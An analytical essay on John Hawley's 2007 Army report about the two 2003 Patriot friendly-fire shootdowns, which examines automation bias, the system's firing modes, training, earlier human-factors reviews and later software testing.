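# John Hawley's 2007 US Army report on the Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns and trust in automation

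## The Patriot system and the two shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. In the opening weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot units shot down two aircraft from their own side, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew. The military term for killing one's own or allied forces is fratricide, also called friendly fire.

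In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the engineering psychologist John K. Hawley (2007) asked why two decades of human-factors reviews had not led to a warning before these two losses. The reviews were part of MANPRINT (Manpower and Personnel Integration), the Army's programme for fitting systems and soldiers to each other. Hawley wrote the report for the Army Research Laboratory, whose staff had spent much of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train. By his count, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, of which nine destroyed Iraqi missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent.

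### How a Patriot engagement runs

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, up to eight launchers, a power plant, an antenna mast and a truck-mounted cabin called the engagement control station, from which the crew runs the other equipment. According to *Patriot*, a reference page by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a battery needs about 90 soldiers, but only two to four sit in the control station. A tactical control officer approves targets and checks them against the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a unit may fire. A tactical control assistant carries out the launch commands, and a communications operator monitors communications with headquarters and the other batteries. *MOS 14E* (2019), a U.S. Army article on Patriot's enlisted specialists, also describes an enlisted soldier launching the missiles once the officer has authorised it.

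Several batteries make up a battalion, which has a command centre called the Information and Coordination Central. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a US Army field manual, a tactical director and an assistant sit there at two consoles, with a panel between them showing every battery's status. The centre exchanges data with the brigade above it and with the Air Force. The batteries have only Patriot's internal data link, so they get the wider air picture through the battalion.

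An engagement begins when the radar detects an object and the system opens a track, the record of that object shown on the crew's screens. The system then classifies the object as an aircraft, a tactical ballistic missile (the short-range kind that was Patriot's main target in 2003) or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions and so threatens the battery itself. The battery also sends an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. The track is labelled unknown, friendly or hostile, and the battery may engage a hostile one.

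After the decision to fire, the control station's computer sends a launch command to one of the launchers. The radar picks up the interceptor after launch and guides it towards the target over a two-way data link. The older PAC-2 interceptor explodes close to its target. The PAC-3, which was first used in combat in 2003, turns on its own radar seeker near the end of its flight and destroys the target by hitting it.

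Patriot has two firing modes, which Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars*, a later and more personal account. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight. The CSIS description, in which only the final launch decision needs a human, fits semi-automatic mode but not automatic mode, which can launch without human approval.

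In semi-automatic mode, Patriot was a modest step up from the earlier Hawk missile system. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-ballistic-missile system designed to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more crowded and ambiguous air, and Hawley complains that its automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement under way. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use that mode. Patriot later took on the role of intercepting ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to take part in each step, so crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army continued to rely on it afterwards.

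### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet when the missile struck at 02:48 local time on 23 March. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The fullest public account of the loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The board shared evidence with the parallel US investigations.

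The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no response and fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

The Board listed eight contributory factors. One was those same rules, which it thought too weak to protect a friendly aircraft from such a mistake. Another was the Patriot software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. A Tornado starting its descent into Ali Al Salem met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

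A reply to Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but the Tornado's transponder was not. Ground crew had checked the transponder before engine start, and a British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft had logged no fault. The Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. It thought a power supply failure was the most likely cause, and some failures of that kind might not show up in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times and had not turned the system off.

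All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Board held that this made the accident more likely. Whether it made a difference that night is less clear, because if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado could not have replied in Mode 1 either.

The battery may have lacked the codes because it was isolated. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and the battery could contact battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning a battery working on its own, not a firing mode. The Board believed that a better view of the wider airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

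Training was also a factor. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. The Ministry of Defence summary adds that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if this crew had held fire.

It is uncertain how long the crew could have held fire. The Board estimated that they had about one minute to decide, but Hawley, in an aside on ballistic missile engagements in the 2007 report, put the decision time in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds. Neither figure is easy to dismiss, since the Board had witness statements from British and American personnel and Hawley's team had read the inquiry documents. The habit of firing early looks like a real cause of the deaths if the crew had a minute, but waiting would have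 helped little if they had only ten seconds.

The remaining factors came from planning on both sides. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for its return, but the planners had set these without taking account of where the Patriot batteries were. There was a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but it could not help a crew who did not know theirs had failed. The Board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

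US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower explanation. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined no one.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders apparently wanted an additional check before any launch. Hawley writes that batteries put their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode but kept it from firing until someone returned a launcher to ready. This practice was in force on 2 April, when Lieutenant Nathan White, flying one of two F/A-18s near Karbala in central Iraq, turned back towards the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

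Central Command released a summary of its investigation 20 months later, and The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes its contents. According to the summary, a Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which designated the aircraft's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected the aircraft and mistook it for a missile aimed at the battery and the unit it was defending. Operators at all three posts became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. The three posts' agreement was weaker evidence than three independent reports would have been, because both batteries were using the same kind of system and the centre was working from what they sent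 it. Central Command did not explain how anyone mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile.

In Hawley's account, by contrast, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the tactical director either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. Its PAC-3 interceptor turned on its seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on the F/A-18 that happened to be there.

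The two accounts differ on what the radar had detected and on what the centre ordered. The second difference may be smaller than it looks, because Hawley thinks the order amounted to an order to engage, and a short official summary could well have described it that way.

The accounts of the track are harder to reconcile. Central Command described a real aircraft that was mislabeled, while in 2017 Hawley described a phantom track. In the 2007 report, however, Hawley wrote that the F/A-18 "was misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile", which is closer to Central Command's version. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, also described an aircraft classified as an attacking ballistic missile. Both descriptions may be shorthand for the more complicated story, or the phantom track may not have been the settled view at the time.

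Accounts also differ on discipline. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". According to Hawley, an Army board of inquiry recommended a general officer reprimand for the tactical director, for failing to terminate the engagement after launch. He thought this unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Both statements can be true if someone higher up rejected the recommendation. General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings, and the spokeswoman did not know its outcome. The reason for the reprimand slightly supports Hawley's version of the launch, because a board that believed the tactical director had deliberately ordered it would probably have objected to the order rather than to the failure to terminate the engagement.

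After this second loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request authorisation. The decision effectively ended Patriot's role in the campaign, and the units fired no more missiles in it.

### The Defense Science Board's review

The Defense Science Board set up a task force on Patriot's performance in August 2003. Its full report is secret, but a short public summary appeared in January 2005. The task force judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine caused damage or loss of life. Patriot's job in this war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend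 itself against anti-radiation missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft.

Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over the same period as those nine engagements, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The task force reasoned that, with about 60 batteries in the field, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could lead to fratricide. Hawley's 18 per cent, two losses in 11 engagements, is a very high rate, but the same two losses amount to only about one in every 20,000 sorties. Both figures are correct. When almost every object in the sky is friendly, a system can identify nearly all of them correctly and still be wrong about a large share of the few it fires on.

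The task force counted three fratricide incidents. The third came the day after a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado, having mistaken it for an anti-radiation missile. A US F-16 fired on another Patriot battery, about 30 miles south of Najaf, after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. According to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, the battery's radar had locked on to the F-16, which responded with an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but caused no reported casualties.

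The task force warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls. One was that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly. This did not surprise anyone who had followed the training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that there had never been enough resolve to fix the problem properly.

The task force found that situational awareness was poor across the whole air defence force. Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships could not reliably exchange data or match one another's tracks. A battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its own battalion.

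The last shortfall was how the Army operated Patriot. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and operators had learned to trust the software. Heavy missile attacks would require this approach, but it was poorly suited to Iraq in 2003. The task force wanted operators to have more control, which would mean changing software, displays and training.

### The firing mode in each case

"Largely automatic" describes the protocol in general. For the individual shootdowns the evidence is patchier.

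| Source | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | No mode named; the crew launched the missile | Not covered |
| American Forces Press Service | No mode named; the crew fired | Not covered |
| The Washington Post | No mode named | No mode named; the command centre ordered the launch |
| Hawley in 2017 | Automatic, by implication | Automatic, for ballistic missiles |
| Defense Science Board | No mode named for the case | No mode named for the case |

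Hawley implies that the Patriot engaged the Tornado automatically. He writes that the standby arrangement let the system "remain in automatic engagement mode", which suggests it was already in that mode, and he traces both losses to the Army's original decision to switch to automatic. The RAF Board's wording, in which the crew had a minute to decide and then launched, reads more like an operator's decision to fire. This is not conclusive, because an official summary might use the same words for a crew who let an automatic engagement run.

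Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported that the crew in the F-16 incident left their Patriot on automatic while they took cover. It also said that an Army lessons-learned briefing advised against automatic operation. The sentence it quoted in support, "Every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units", is ambiguous, because the RAF Board used "autonomous" to describe a battery cut off from its headquarters.

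It is unclear whether the battery that shot down the Tornado was in semi-automatic or automatic mode, which affects how one judges the crew's mistake. In semi-automatic mode, someone approved the shot based on a symbol and a silent transponder, whereas in automatic mode the system would fire unless the crew stopped it. Automation bias, the unwarranted over-reliance on automation that Hawley diagnosed, could explain either mistake.

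## How the report explains the shootdowns

### The Patriot Vigilance project

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, sent an email asking how to "establish vigilance at the proper time" in a job that consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question soon reached Hawley at the Army Research Laboratory. According to Hawley, Vane thought that Patriot operators had shown a "lack of vigilance", had not understood what was on their displays and had placed "absolute trust in automation". The laboratory called its work the Patriot Vigilance project.

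Official boards had already reconstructed the two shootdowns, so Vane instead wanted to know how the air defence branch had got into a position where such incidents were "almost inevitable". The team briefed him in October 2004, after a summer and autumn of reading, interviews and observation.

The project's choice of question limited what it could establish. Hawley describes his causal model as explanatory "in a broad, conceptual manner", and he did not go through the operators' actions step by step. He does not give the number of interviews or compare the crews who fired with crews who tracked friendly aircraft and held fire. Several of his most damaging quotations come from classified board reports, so outside readers cannot check their context.

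Hawley also had a view before he started. He had worked on Patriot development studies from the late 1970s until 1984, and in 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper on the human problems of automated air defence. He returned to the subject for another Army institute in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994). A senior warrant officer from the Army's investigating team later told him that the 1992 paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the 2003 war. It counts in favour of Hawley's explanation that he wrote it 11 years before the event, without hindsight. But someone who has long expected a certain kind of failure is also likely to interpret a later failure that way, and the general who commissioned the study had named excessive trust before it began.

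*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) is a later version of the 1992 paper, published as the project's technical report. It mostly reviews research on automation and mentions the shootdowns only briefly.

### From design to automation bias

Hawley's causal model begins with "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate functions, and users adopt them, without due regard for the effect on human performance. The idea comes from a 1997 article by two human-factors researchers, Parasuraman and Riley, who distinguished between misuse (relying on automation too much), disuse (neglecting it) and abuse (designers or managers automating functions without considering the people who will work with them). "Undisciplined automation" is a milder name for abuse, and Hawley defines it in almost the same way. Parasuraman and Riley also argued that abuse by designers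 can promote misuse by operators, which let Hawley connect Patriot's design to how its crews used it.

Patriot's designers expected operators to "take care of" whatever the system could not handle. Hawley found that designers and testers had paid little explicit attention to what those leftover tasks were, or whether people could reasonably do them. They also had not worked out how to train people for the tasks, or how reliable the system and its crew would be together.

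The tasks left to operators mattered because the system made mistakes. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's automated logic sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers' software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operator training, tactics and units' standing procedures did not cover it. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, cites evidence that testers had identified the specific risk of Patriot mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. If so, the crew that shot down the Tornado did not know about the fault they encountered, even though testers had already found it.

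Patriot's seeming success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 made such faults easier to ignore. Anecdotal reports from that war described near misses with friendly aircraft, which Hawley attributed in 2017 to classification and identification problems in automatic mode. The Army nevertheless came home "very full of itself", in his words. Developers showed little urgency about misclassification, units went along with them, and crews still believed that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army's board of inquiry wrote of a "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

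Training reinforced this faith. Crews practised air battles much as they practised setting up their equipment, by mastering routines. According to Hawley and colleagues, classroom lessons covered facts and tactics, and simulator sessions covered which buttons to press, but trainees got little practice deciding what to do in a given situation. The Army's board criticised this as "rote drills". Units evaluated their crews on the same drills, so a crew could pass and believe itself ready for combat. The board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

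The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts in the battery's control station and the battalion's command centre. In Hawley's later account, the Army had reduced crews' experience and training after 1991, as it came to rely on automatic mode.

The chain of causes Hawley describes ends in automation bias, which he treats as a form of misuse. Operators with this bias may fail to monitor the system or may readily do whatever it recommends. The Army had reason to know of the danger, because two years before the war Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) had described how people sometimes rely on automated aids too much and sometimes too little. Their report, *A Framework of Automation Use*, was written for Hawley's own laboratory. Lee and See (2004) give examples of both problems in *Trust in Automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated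 navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

### From operator to supervisor

A change in the operator's job underlies this chain. In older air defence systems, people controlled the equipment directly. Patriot crews increasingly exercised supervisory control, meaning that the machine did the task while they monitored it and intervened when needed.

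Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level one the computer offers no help, and at level ten it acts alone and ignores the operator. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, which matches Patriot's semi-automatic mode. At level six it gives the operator a limited time to veto the action, which is roughly how automatic mode works. Although the two modes are only one level apart, an operator who does nothing prevents the action in semi-automatic mode and allows it in automatic mode.

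Supervising an automated process is harder than it looks. In an influential paper on industrial automation, Bainbridge (1983) observed that the operator must watch for faults and may have to take over. Diagnosing a fault requires understanding the process, and taking over requires skill in manual control. The psychologist James Reason added that elaborate safety defences make a system opaque to the people who control it, while cheap computing has moved them further from the process.

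Hawley borrows the phrase "Catch-22 of human supervisory control" from Reason's 1990 book *Human Error*. Designers keep people in automated systems to handle unforeseen emergencies, but automation deprives those people of the practice and close familiarity with the process that they would need to do so.

Hawley and colleagues cite research that found even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. More reliable automation does not necessarily help, because it does more harm when it finally fails.

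Hawley argues that automation fails because it is brittle, meaning that it breaks down in unusual or ambiguous situations. The Tornado shootdown is a clear example, because the aircraft's routine descent met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The F/A-18 shootdown may have involved another kind of brittleness. Ding describes how Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could generate "ghost tracks", false trajectories that looked like those of ballistic missiles. This fits Hawley's later account of a false track caused by electromagnetic interference.

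In 2017 Hawley also described crews that learn by rote as brittle, because they can handle only the situations in their drills. Such crews are a poor backup for brittle software, since both are likely to fail in the same unfamiliar conditions.

### Responsibility and remedies

Vane had begun with the operators' lack of vigilance. Hawley warned against laying "too much blame" on them and traced their shortcomings to decisions made years earlier by concept developers, software engineers, writers of procedures, trainers and commanders. He also thought that developers and users had "edged into" the situation of 2003 by adding automation to cope with new threats without changing training, staffing and procedures to match.

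There is good reason to look above the crews for an explanation. The crews in the control stations had not seen the test results, and they could not allow for a fault they hadn't been told about. But "almost inevitable" is too strong for any particular crew, because the United States deployed up to 40 Patriot batteries and most of them shot down no friendly aircraft. The phrase is more plausible for the force as a whole, which had many chances to make the same mistake.

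In October 2004 the team recommended re-examining automation, operators' roles and command relationships so that soldiers would make the final decision in any engagement. Uncritically accepting the system's recommendation would not count as a decision. The team also recommended developing more effective missile crews and command teams. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley explained that the team had deliberately asked for "expertise", not "training". By expertise, the team meant the ability to think critically about a developing situation, which takes several years of full-time work to acquire.

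Hawley presents the Defense Science Board's review as reinforcing his team's conclusions. The board's task force finished its work in June 2004, months before the October briefing, and its list of briefings includes none from his laboratory. The two groups therefore seem to have reached similar conclusions separately, although both drew on the military's own investigations.

### What the 18 per cent measures

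Hawley's 18 per cent is the share of Patriot's engagements that destroyed a friendly aircraft. The chance that Patriot would fire on a friendly aircraft during any one sortie was much lower, about one in 20,500.

A simple model connects the two figures. Suppose Patriot engages all *E* enemy missiles and has a probability *p* of mistakenly engaging each of *F* friendly sorties. The expected number of mistaken engagements is *pF*, and their share of all engagements is *pF* / (*pF* + *E*). With nine enemy missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, the share changes with *p* as follows.

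| Mistaken engagements per friendly sortie | Expected friendly aircraft engaged | Share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 20,500 (the 2003 rate) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 451,000 | 0.09 | 1% |

To bring the share down from 18 per cent to 1 per cent, Patriot would have needed an error rate about 22 times lower. The share depends just as much on the number of enemy missiles. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at defended areas and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been 0.2 per cent. The 18 per cent figure is therefore not in itself evidence of automation bias.

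The number of sorties is only a proxy for the number of chances Patriot had to make a mistake. Some aircraft may never have come within view of a Patriot radar, while others may have passed several batteries that each observed them many times. If there were two million observations, which is within the range the Defense Science Board thought possible, the error rate would be one in a million. But repeated observations are not independent trials, since an aircraft with a broken transponder will never answer.

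The share is based on only 11 engagements, two of them mistaken. If each engagement were an independent draw, that result would be statistically compatible with an underlying share anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. Ding gives 25 per cent, or three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, but one of the three is the F-16's attack on a Patriot battery, in which Patriot did not fire.

The 18 per cent also combines two kinds of target. Crews engaged ten supposed ballistic missiles, and nine of those engagements were correct. The only supposed anti-radiation missile they engaged was the Tornado. One case cannot establish an error rate, but crews had no correct engagements in this war to justify trusting that classification.

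The relative numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft support part of Hawley's argument. In a mass missile attack, a crew that believes a missile symbol will usually be right. In Iraq, where friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, the same symbol was much weaker evidence of a real threat. Teaching crews to trust the system "without question" did not account for this difference.

### Bias or reasonable reliance

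Hawley's causal chain leaves out the Tornado's failed transponder, and it deals with the battery's missing communications only indirectly, as part of a wider problem of situational awareness. A working transponder would have saved the aircraft, and a better view of the airspace might have too. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published Hawley's later paper, called the causes "a complex mix of human and machine failures", which describes the Tornado case more fairly than any single causal chain that ends with the operator's thinking.

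Ding thinks the main problem is how the military buys software. Under the "waterfall" model, developers fix the requirements at the start and leave most user evaluation until the end, when it is too late to change the basic design. Ding relies partly on Hawley's writings and an interview with him, and much of this account traces the earlier causes of the first step in Hawley's explanation. They differ more on expertise, because Ding thinks that even experienced operators had too little time and information to override the system and so could not have reduced the risk substantially.

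The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had poor information. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot software already used the lack of an IFF response as one of its criteria for identifying a hostile missile, so the crew's unanswered IFF query partly repeated the reasoning behind the missile symbol. The lack of a response was also weak evidence of an enemy, because Mode 4 IFF had performed so badly in exercises.

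Hawley defines automation bias as *unwarranted* reliance. Showing it in a particular crew would require evidence that the crew had reason to doubt the system and time to act on the doubt. On the public evidence, this crew had been taught to trust Patriot, knew of no fault in its classifications and made the one check that the sources mention. Their reliance was mistaken, but it seems reasonable given what they knew. A better-prepared crew might have noticed something in the track's speed or height that did not fit a missile, but the public accounts do not describe what else was on the display.

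The evidence for bias could be stronger in the F/A-18 case. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, finding that there had been enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch. If the board was right, this is the sort of contrary evidence that a biased operator overlooks. Hawley dismisses the finding as hindsight and so gives up some of the best support for his diagnosis.

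The RAF summary puts the crew's decision time at one minute and Hawley's 2007 report puts it at under ten seconds, but neither defines the interval. The minute might run from the symbol's appearance to the last useful moment to fire, and the ten seconds might be the time the crew actually took. In that case both figures could be correct, and the habit of engaging early would account for the difference.

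If both figures measure the same interval, the one-minute figure has somewhat better support. Hawley mentions his figure only in passing, while discussing a different kind of target. The Ministry of Defence summary gives the minute right after stating that a delay would probably have led the system to reclassify the aircraft, which implies that the crew had some time to wait. Ding cites this summary for the claim that operators had very little time, but the point about delay suggests that a more sceptical crew could have saved the aircraft. If the crew had less than ten seconds, Ding's argument is much stronger, and the best remedies would have been better IFF, tighter criteria and safer routes for returning aircraft.

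Hawley would probably reply that these explanations are compatible, since a failed transponder and an isolated battery are the kinds of abnormal conditions the Army kept people in the system to handle. In the 2007 report, he points out that the Army had assumed operators could compensate for known classification faults but had never tested this. By 2017 he doubted that any amount of training would be adequate, and he called reliable supervisory control of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation".

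This supports Hawley's claim about undisciplined automation well, because a task that no crew could perform is a design fault. It supports automation bias less well as an explanation of what the crews did, because their trust in the system explains less if they could have known or done little anyway. "Unwarranted" describes the Army's trust in Patriot better than that of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the Army had the test results.

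## Why earlier reviews missed the problem, and what the Army changed

In 2006, while helping to test new Patriot software, Hawley's team discussed their findings with the officer responsible for Patriot at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command. The officer pointed out that the Army had done MANPRINT work on the system for more than 20 years and asked, "How did we miss all of the things you wrote about?" The team also had to consider whether reviewers had noticed the problems but nothing had come of it. They searched the available MANPRINT assessments and test reports back to the mid-1980s, and this search became the core of the 2007 report.

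### What the reviewers examined

The Army formalised MANPRINT in 1985, after fielding Patriot. The programme nominally covered seven domains: human factors engineering, manpower, personnel, training, system safety, health hazards and soldier survivability. But Hawley found that the early Patriot reviews dealt mainly with human factors engineering, the fit between a person and a machine's controls. Reviewers checked controls, displays and symbols against the military's human-engineering standard. They also relied on "user juries", panels of recognised experts who gave their opinions in questionnaires and interviews.

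These methods can show whether a symbol is easy to read, but not whether an operator will notice when it is wrong. Questionnaires also depend on what people already understand. Operators who are new to a function "don't know what they don't know", as Hawley puts it, so they may leave out the most important problem.

Such reviews suited the early Patriot, but reviewers assessed the later upgrades in much the same way, even as the crew's job shifted towards supervisory control. Hawley attributes this partly to habit and partly to the way the Army had set up MANPRINT. Each domain worked separately, and the regulations described integration as valuable but provided no means of achieving it. More automation changed what operators had to do and therefore what training they needed, but no single domain covered the connection between the two.

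Hawley concludes that the reviewers missed two "elephants in the middle of the room". Crews were gradually losing real control over engagements, and the job had come to require expertise that more of the usual training would not provide. The MANPRINT documents discuss neither issue. They also never mention the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 or the Iranian airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, although human-factors researchers had written widely about both, and the systems involved had much in common with Patriot.

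Test results had, however, begun to show some of the human errors that appeared in 2003. The usual response was to call them isolated training issues that schools or units could fix later, but for the most part nobody did. Reviewers seem to have seen some of the signs without identifying the underlying problem. The contractor, the developers and the Army's testers overlooked or played down the same issues. Hawley concedes that he cannot be certain the reviewers missed them completely, since someone may have raised them without writing them down.

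### The warnings of the early 1990s

Hawley says his team tried not to judge old reviews by later standards. His work from before the shootdowns offers a partial check on whether they succeeded. The 1992 paper is of limited use because only the 2005 version is public. Hawley says he drew on it when he urged system and training developers to be cautious about automatic mode, and that he "got nowhere". His 1994 research note is better evidence because the Army released it nine years before the shootdowns.

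In the note, Hawley warned that poorly designed automation can cause operators to lose situational awareness and, over time, their skills. He criticised even Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which operators used a keyboard and switches to respond to the machine's decisions. This gave decision makers the impression that people had a meaningful role, but he questioned whether they did. He also observed that the military tended to train people for automated systems much as it had for manual ones.

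The note is less clear about expertise. Hawley wrote that people must pass through every stage from novice to expert, but he also thought intelligent software aids might produce satisfactory results with much less training. He did not mention fratricide or misclassified aircraft. He had identified the loss of human control well before 2003, but he seems to have become more insistent on expertise later.

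The note also described a simulator for studying more flexible automation. Operators could have set the level of automation anywhere between Patriot's two modes, for example by identifying tracks largely by hand but automating the engagements. The project ran out of money before its experiments began. Hawley admitted there was no evidence that flexible automation would solve the problem, and cited an air defence experiment in which operators with an intelligent interface handled less critical tracks worse than operators without one.

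After the war, an Army briefing described a loss of skill like the one Hawley had feared. According to Government Executive's account of the briefing, Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly to counter ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed for situational awareness had "atrophied". The Army attributed this to the focus of training, whereas Hawley had blamed automation in his note.

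### The PDB-6 test

Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6) was a software upgrade meant to correct many of the faults that surfaced in 2003. The Army ran the main user test from August to November 2006, according to *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office assesses weapons independently of the services. Hawley's team served as the MANPRINT evaluator.

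The test included a new Fire Coordination Center in the battalion command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre of a Navy Aegis cruiser. If the new centre succeeded, it would take over firing decisions from the battery control station and battalion centre. Hawley saw this as an implicit admission that two people in a van could no longer run engagements. The Army still had to show that the new centre gave soldiers a better understanding of the air picture and that they could act on it in time.

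The test unit trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that the unit completed its training events, but that individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. Hawley's 2007 report adds that the training paid too little attention to air battle operations, set inadequate standards and gave soldiers poor feedback. During the test, fratricides like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. Hawley gives no numbers, so it is unclear whether the upgrade had reduced the error rate.

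DOT&E's *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, the following year's entry under the same title, supports his concern about the crews. It found that PDB-6 increased some operators' workload and that some tasks required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. It also reported successes that Hawley does not mention, including that Patriot intercepted its targets in all three flight tests and worked with other air defence systems much better than in 2002.

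The test was weak in several areas that had mattered in 2003. The Army had only one flight simulator, so it could test only one battery at a time, whereas the F/A-18 shootdown involved two batteries and a command centre. DOT&E also asked the Army to upgrade its simulators to model IFF, the safeguard that failed in the Tornado case. The Army had also not yet done a required flight test against a realistic anti-radiation missile, which is what the crew mistook the Tornado for. It had obtained a suitable target through the Navy but lost it to a higher-priority project.

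Poor training created a more basic problem by making test results hard to interpret. If a crew shoots down a simulated friendly aircraft, the software may have misled them, or they may not have learned to use it properly. Testers who do not know how skilled the crew was beforehand cannot tell which. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses the term "hollow test" for one that meets the requirement to hold a test but adds no knowledge about the system. Planners often try to rescue such a test by scripting events around the crew's weaknesses, but this removes some of the surprises that a realistic test should contain. Hawley saw a great deal of this scripting in 2006.

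The soldiers' poor preparation also limits what Hawley can conclude from the test. He cannot use it to show that the Fire Coordination Center was a bad idea, or that PDB-6 was worse than the old software. But a unit could still go through months of Army training and make the mistakes of 2003, which matters for safety whether the software or the training was more at fault.

Hawley's team nevertheless came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release of PDB-6, on the promise that the Army would fix the problems later. The formal request for release mostly left out the human performance and training problems.

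### The four lessons

Hawley drew four lessons: initial concepts matter, training matters, testing must be more rigorous, and lessons must lead to change.

Patriot's developers assumed that automation would eliminate many human performance problems and reduce the need for training. Both assumptions proved wrong, and Hawley argues that a flawed concept may be impossible to correct once development is under way. He compares Patriot with the Advanced Automation System, an air traffic control project on which the US Federal Aviation Administration spent more than $3.5 billion. The project collapsed in the 1990s because controllers were reluctant to accept the system and tests raised doubts about its reliability. The comparison is imperfect because Patriot performed its main job well in 2003 and the Army later changed how its automatic mode fires.

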